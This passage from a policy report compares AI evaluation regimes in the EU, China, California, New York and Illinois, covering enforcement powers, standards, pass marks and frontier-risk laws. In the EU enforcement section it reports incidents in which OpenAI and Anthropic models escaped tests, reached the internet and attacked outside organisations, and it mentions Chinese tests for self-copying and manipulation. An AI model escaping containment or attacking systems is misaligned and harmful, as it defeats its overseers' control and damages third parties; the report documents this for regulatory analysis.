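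This is much more than a CAISI agreement or the Seoul pledge provides, but developers can avoid the outside test in two ways. They can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or fail to find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption prevents needless repetition, but it depends on the developer's comparison being right. The second is understandable when few organisations can do the work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty, and developers have no particular reason to end the shortage.

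In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A developer could give an evaluator access to the model's internals or only a chat window, and argue in either case that the access was appropriate for the test. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to decide whether that argument was sound.

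The code has no pass mark either. The AI Act says codes should contain key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes none and says not to expect any in the final version. Signatories instead define their own risk tiers based on what a model can do, decide which tiers are acceptable, and justify these choices to the AI Office. The developer therefore proposes the limit and a public authority reviews it, whereas in the worked clause in the first section, somebody accountable to the public chose the limit of one task in ten. The code's approach can work if the authority has enough staff and is willing to reject a bad proposal.

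### Signatories and companies outside the code

The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it. The signatories include Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the official list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, an online collection of evidence about AI. Anthropic has also signed, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

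A company that refuses the code must still comply with Article 55 by some other appropriate method, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The code is therefore voluntary in a limited sense, because a company that doesn't sign it will probably still have to explain itself by reference to it.

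The AI Office checks whether signatories keep their commitments under the code, and it can act against them if a failure breaches the Act. This is the main difference from the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which nobody had the authority to say what Google's pledge meant. The Commission may, however, take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

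The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four relevant articles. The last column below shows how far the Commission had publicly used each one by 6 December.

| Article | Power | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers in August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October |
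| 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it, and require access | None announced |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage gives the higher limit, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

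Cornelißen points out that the Commission can fine a company for breaking the main rules, for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is the same in each case, so a developer that expects a bad result cannot lower it by keeping the testers out. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Article 92 also allows access to source code. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute has comparable power.

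The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests covered security, monitoring after release and whether developers allow independent external testing. They went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the office, so the best-known laboratories were not necessarily the first to receive them.

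The first serious cases came from accidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and sent them requests for information.

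On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So enforcement has begun, but it has not yet produced a penalty or a ruling on what counts as an adequate evaluation.

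### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The Act is product legislation and depends on ideas such as "placing on the market". If a model attacked somebody before it went on sale, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

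The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties begin with a model's main training run and last until the developer retires the model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since requiring a developer to finish an evaluation before release would be of little use if the developer had no obligations until release. But the exemption is in the text, and a court might well prefer the text. A narrower case over a missing report may be easier to win, because a regulator can prove that a report is missing much more easily than that a risk assessment is inadequate. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library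 of software. The Commission has acknowledged this.

Another problem is that the evaluation unit is too small to examine every major release in depth, though Europe has some testing capacity beyond it. The unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

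The Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice". This resembles the British approach, except that the Commission's dialogue can end in a fine. That threat may weaken if the Commission never acts on it. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports on an open letter that urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price".

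### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems depend much more on technical standards. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a bank that buys credit-scoring software needs to know what that means. If 5% of borrowers default, a program that predicts nobody will default is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. A standard therefore has to specify which errors to count, on what data, and how to report them.

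A "harmonised standard" is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards, to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Danish Standards hosts the secretariat of their Joint Technical Committee 21, which divides the drafting among working groups. National standards bodies then collect comments on the drafts and vote. Once a standard is final, the Commission checks it against the law and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

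Once a harmonised standard is published in the Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. For most uses, the developer does the conformity assessment itself. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, it may do so only if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise it must pay an independent body. Committee members from biometrics companies therefore have an interest in seeing the standards finished.

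The committee missed the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's original request. On 19 October 2026, almost 18 months later, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It appears to be the first AI Act standard to complete the process. If so, the other nine subjects were still outstanding in October, including accuracy and robustness, which come closest to evaluation.

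EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company assigns responsibilities, which records it keeps and how it responds to problems. An auditor can check all of this. As with the process provisions in NIST's outline, a company could comply in full and still sell a system that makes poor decisions, until the standards on performance arrive.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards were late, companies would have had binding duties and no agreed way to meet them. The EU therefore changed the timetable through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

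| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation kept the schedule for the duties on general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

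According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, an earlier version would have started the high-risk rules once standards or similar specifications were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Legislators sensibly chose fixed dates instead. Under the earlier version, a committee full of companies that the law covers could have delayed the rules, up to the final date, by working slowly. Fixed dates mostly remove that incentive, although a committee that has seen one deadline move may reasonably hope for another extension.

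Because of the delay, someone whom faulty software rejects for a loan in early 2027 will not have the protection that the Act promised for 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the case for the delay, which is that companies need the standards to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. If the committees fail again, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would need enough technical staff to do this, though, and most of the expertise is in the companies.

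### Does industry dominate the drafting?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, examined the membership of Joint Technical Committee 21 in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Of the 143 members it identified, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each. The group argued that the EU had let the technology industry write the rules for its own products.

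CEN and CENELEC answer such criticism by pointing to their procedures. National standards bodies, not companies, vote on a finished standard after a public consultation, and the drafters are supposed to reach consensus. Organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses can take part at European level. The Commission must also be satisfied that a standard meets its request before the presumption of conformity applies. A committee without engineers from AI companies would probably write standards that nobody could use.

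The reply is stronger on the final vote than on the drafting. A national body can approve or reject a text when it votes but has limited scope to rewrite it, so most of the influence lies with people who attend working groups for years, often at a company's expense. The membership figures are also limited, because they group consultants with the companies that hire them and don't record which arguments prevailed. The best evidence would be a record of who proposed each important change and whether the committee accepted it.

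Outsiders have trouble getting such a record. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make sure the drafting becomes more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The pressure to finish quickly makes transparency harder. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that small groups of experts could complete the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip its final formal vote if it had passed the earlier one. This should save months, but it cuts back the stages where a late or poorly funded participant could still object.

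The general rules on European standards may also change. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

Private organisations write harmonised standards and usually sell them, but EU judges have gradually come to treat the documents more like legislation.

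In the first important case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a building company sued the supplier of crushed rock it had used under a youth centre in Dublin, after the building cracked. The contract relied on an Irish version of a European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law", even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to follow it.

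The Court also limited the standard's legal effect in contract disputes. The national court did not have to accept the standard's method as the only way to prove compliance, or apply the presumption that a conforming product was fit for use. For AI, this suggests that a developer could satisfy the regulator by following a standard and still lose a contract case to a hospital that showed the developer's system had failed in practice. The ruling also means that judges may have to decide what a phrase about robustness means, even if the committee chose vague wording because its members disagreed.

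EU law required cigarette manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by methods in ISO standards, which were on sale but not published in the Official Journal. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the method understated what smokers inhale, because their fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that the testing machine leaves open. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the standards could bind manufacturers, who had access to them through their national standards bodies, but could not bind the general public without official publication. An AI evaluation standard could have a similar flaw, and outside critics would struggle to find it without reading the method.

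*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four of them, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overruled both. It held that people must be able to read a standard that forms part of EU law, so that they can find out their rights and check whether a product complies, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards, and it did not order the standards bodies to put them all online free of charge.

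Researchers, campaigners and small companies should therefore be able to request a free copy of EN 18286 from the Commission. That puts them in a much stronger position than a developer trying to learn the threshold in the unpublished US framework. However, this right could conflict with good testing, because if a harmonised standard contained the questions in a hacking test, anybody could request them and developers could train their models on the answers.

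EU law allows the Commission to withhold documents whose disclosure would harm public security, and no competing public interest can override that exception. The exception would probably cover test questions about nerve agents, but it is less likely to cover a set of loan applications for testing credit software. To keep such material secret, a committee could publish only the protocol in the standard and leave an accredited laboratory to hold the questions, much as NIST does in its hidden tests. The laboratory would then decide how hard the legal test was in practice, so a developer that failed would need a way to appeal.

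## China's security test for generative AI services

China has had numerical pass marks for public chatbots since 2024, while the EU is still waiting for its standards on accuracy and robustness. A company tests its service against a published standard and reports the results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can keep the service offline until it is satisfied. The tests mostly measure what a chatbot says about forbidden subjects and provide much less information about what it could help somebody do.

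### The law and the filing

The legal duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model for internal use without taking the test.

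Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, and officials seem to read it broadly. In practice it covers chatbots and image generators open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024. Providers must also cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be ordered to suspend the service, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked.

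Bit Wise describes "filing" as a demanding process. The company submits its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to try the model before launch, and it may have to retrain the model several times. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may do so for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

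Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's view better. However, the lawyers also said that the procedures kept changing, and their interviews predate the current national standard.

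China had 302 filed services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of new filings. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model someone else had already filed. Every service must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

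### Who wrote the test

TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the test in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

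The national standard lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and eight are universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. The other ten are research institutes and state bodies, including the national cybersecurity emergency team and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The list includes no consumer or campaign groups, whereas civil society made up a small share of the European committee.

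### The risks and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all of them, and update it at least once a month.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
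| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums account for 1,130 questions:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

The company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

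The assessor then takes random samples and applies these marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
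| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company must also sample the source, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The test draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and an assessor need only sample half of it. Some press accounts get the size of the test slightly wrong. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2,000-question exam.

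Under TC260-003, the company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, so named managers are at least answerable for the numbers.

The national standard made some of the numbers in TC260-003 less firm. Its main text contains the 90% threshold for answers and the 5% limit on sources. The refusal rates and the other thresholds for training data, which were requirements in TC260-003, are now in an appendix labelled "for reference".

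### A worked example

Suppose a company tests the minimum number of questions, and people judge 88 of the service's 1,000 answers unacceptable:

(1,000 − 88) / 1,000 = 91.2%

This is a pass. The service could have given 100 bad answers and still passed, but 101 would be too many, although chance alone could push a service near the limit to either side. Suppose the software check gives a similar result. The service then answers 16 of the 300 questions that it should refuse:

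(300 − 16) / 300 ≈ 94.7%

The service has missed the 95% mark by one question. Under the appendix, a service complies with the output requirements only if it reaches every mark, so its good score on the first test doesn't make up for the miss.

The company retrains the model to be more cautious. It now answers only six of the forbidden questions, but it also refuses 20 of the 300 that it should answer:

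20 / 300 ≈ 6.7%

The service fails again, this time for refusing too much, and must cut those 20 refusals to 15. The two limits work against each other, which is good design because without the second, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused nearly everything.

A failing mark does not automatically keep the service offline. Under TC260-003, the company reports that it has "partially met" the requirements, explains why and describes how it will fix the problem. The CAC then decides whether that is good enough.

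### How a recommended standard became compulsory

GB/T 45654-2025 is catalogued as a recommended standard, which is what the "T" means, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But the interim measures require an assessment, and TC260-003 tells companies to use the method it sets out and to submit the report when they file. The introduction to the national standard also says it supports filing and registration. TC260-003 accepts other methods if a company can prove they are equally effective, but the company would have to persuade the officials who control its launch. Most companies presumably find it easier to use the standard.

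Meeting the written minimum does not guarantee acceptance either. The interim measures contain nothing like the EU's presumption of conformity, and the CAC can ask for more. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator required between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. The published minimums were 2,000 and 500, so if the report is right, companies that relied on them would have been badly underprepared.

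### What the scores measure

The test's percentage scores are a less exact measure than they appear, because each company writes its own questions and its own rules for judging the answers. A company that scores 92% may have taken a harder test than one that scores 96%. The CAC's own trials could correct for this, but there is no official information about what its officials ask.

Pooling all the answers into one score also hides serious failures. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else acceptably would score about 97.5%. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but would require larger samples.

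Companies can also prepare for the test, and TelecomLive reports that a "cottage industry" of agencies now coaches them through it. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. It has no rule to keep those questions out of the scored test, although the international testing network advises doing so.

More fundamentally, none of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The list has no category for hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. Officials could perhaps treat a recipe for nerve gas as "other content prohibited by laws", but the test would record only whether the service gave an acceptable answer. A model that could provide the recipe but refuses would get the same mark as one that could not provide it. The method does not require testers to switch off the safeguards or try persistently to elicit the model's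 capabilities.

TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of these dangers, and the national standard omits the passage.

China's test also enforces political censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This objection is strong for the first group of risks but weaker for the groups on discrimination, copyright and privacy, which many other countries also regulate. A democratic government could borrow the system of samples, pass marks and checks before launch, but it would need to test for a different list of risks.

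Chinese officials describe the system as a way to help the industry grow safely. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance" and lower compliance costs, Bit Wise reports. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models as an industrial achievement. The rapid growth in filings suggests that the test has not stifled the market, but it doesn't show how many products companies delayed or abandoned. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials are themselves reluctant to regulate too much for fear that China will fall behind.

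### Chinese tests for frontier risks

Chinese researchers do test for dangerous capabilities, mostly outside the filing system. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses "yellow lines" as early warnings. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. Newer models also scored gradually lower on safety in several areas, including hacking. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 complex hacking scenarios and tests of whether models would try to escape and copy themselves.

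The reassuring result on hacking may already be out of date. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from China and abroad. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*, 2026).

In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, and that CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies are invited to register for the assessments.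 This makes them closer to a voluntary institute's tests than to the CAC's filing.

TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou wants the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. TC260's priorities for the year included AI agent safety but did not specifically mention weapons or hacking. In September it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version was a "toolbox" rather than a binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version recommended "establishing an AI safety assessment system", but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that the science of measurement is still immature in China, as elsewhere.

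If the measurements become good enough, TC260 could add a test for hacking or biological weapons to the next edition of its national standard. The CAC could then enforce it through the existing filing process, probably without a new law. Models that companies never offer to the public would still be exempt.

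## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address catastrophic AI risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks by AI agents, but let each developer choose its own tests and decide which results are acceptable. China's security test, by contrast, has pass marks but leaves out the most dangerous capabilities.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90% and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July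 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its House had passed 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as the rest of the country.

### Which developers the laws cover

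All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but is well below the one in the state laws.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold exempts small companies from those duties, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. A start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a very capable model would not have to write a safety framework if it sold nothing.

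The start-up would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, such as the intended uses. But it would risk little by ignoring these duties, because the penalty clause of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied that limit.

### What developers must publish

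A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. It also sends the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risk from internal use.

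A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

None of the laws specifies a test that developers must use. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk. A company could apparently comply by stating that no outside evaluator took part, much as it could under the "how, if at all" wording of the Seoul commitments.

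The laws fix two weaknesses of the voluntary pledges. Under them, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have had trouble fitting its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro into that exception. If SB 53 had been in force and the model was large enough, Google would have had to publish a report on the day of release.

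The other improvement concerns marginal risk. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so the developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

The laws differ mainly in timing, checking and penalties. This comparison draws on AGORA's text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

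| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes it "in detail" | Describes the developer's approach |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
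| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who can sue over a breach | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

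If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### How "trust but verify" works

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" The state trusts each developer to write its own safety framework, but the developer must publish the framework and follow it. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to do either.

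This gives legal force to documents that the leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. It also creates another way for a technical standard to become binding. If a developer promises in its framework to follow NIST's voluntary guidance on benchmarks, it can be penalised for ignoring that guidance.

SB 53 is weaker on verification because it gives no official a right to test a model or inspect the logs behind a result. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but the state relies on incident reports, a ban on materially false statements, and protection for employees who work on these risks and report violations. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection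 Committee. Removing that protection matters because outside testers often work under contract and may be the first to see a problem.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection before the law took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

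### A weak framework and a strict one

Suppose two large developers are about to release models that are good at hacking. The companies and numbers are invented.

Company A promises in its framework to assess hacking ability "by methods appropriate to the model" and to have senior staff review the results. It runs a short test, and the model completes 30% of the tasks. Senior staff meet and approve the release.

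In its framework, Company B promises to give its model 20 attempts at each of 200 tasks, have an outside laboratory repeat the test, and not release the model if it completes more than 10% of the tasks. The model completes 4%. The outside laboratory is running late, so Company B releases the model without waiting for the laboratory's results.

Only Company B could be penalised, although Company A's model looks more dangerous. Company B broke its own framework. Once all three laws are fully in force, a first violation could cost it $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so an honest report would be good evidence against it. Company A did what it promised. It must summarise its results truthfully, but 30% is not too high under any provision.

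New York could be stricter with Company A. Its law requires a framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", and the new office can write rules to implement the law. The office might decide that "methods appropriate to the model" is not detailed enough. Company A would then have to write more, but it could still choose a limit that its model would pass.

Company B could also weaken its promise. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so Company B could try dropping the outside test the day before the release and telling the public a few weeks later. A court might hold that the old promise still applied until the new version was published, but the wording doesn't settle this.

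A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise as little as possible. This incentive is probably modest so far, because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's maximum fines are far higher. The reputational damage from breaking a safety promise may well exceed the American penalty, and the major developers published frameworks before they had to.

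The California legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before it passed SB 53. Restoring the higher figure would discourage companies from breaking the promises in their frameworks, but it would also give them a stronger reason to make vague ones. Larger penalties would work better if the state also set a minimum for what a framework must promise.

### The Illinois audit

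Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The yearly audits start in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings.

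The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but could make a complicated test hard to check. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

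Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalty as one that breaks its framework, so developers have one less reason to avoid the audit.

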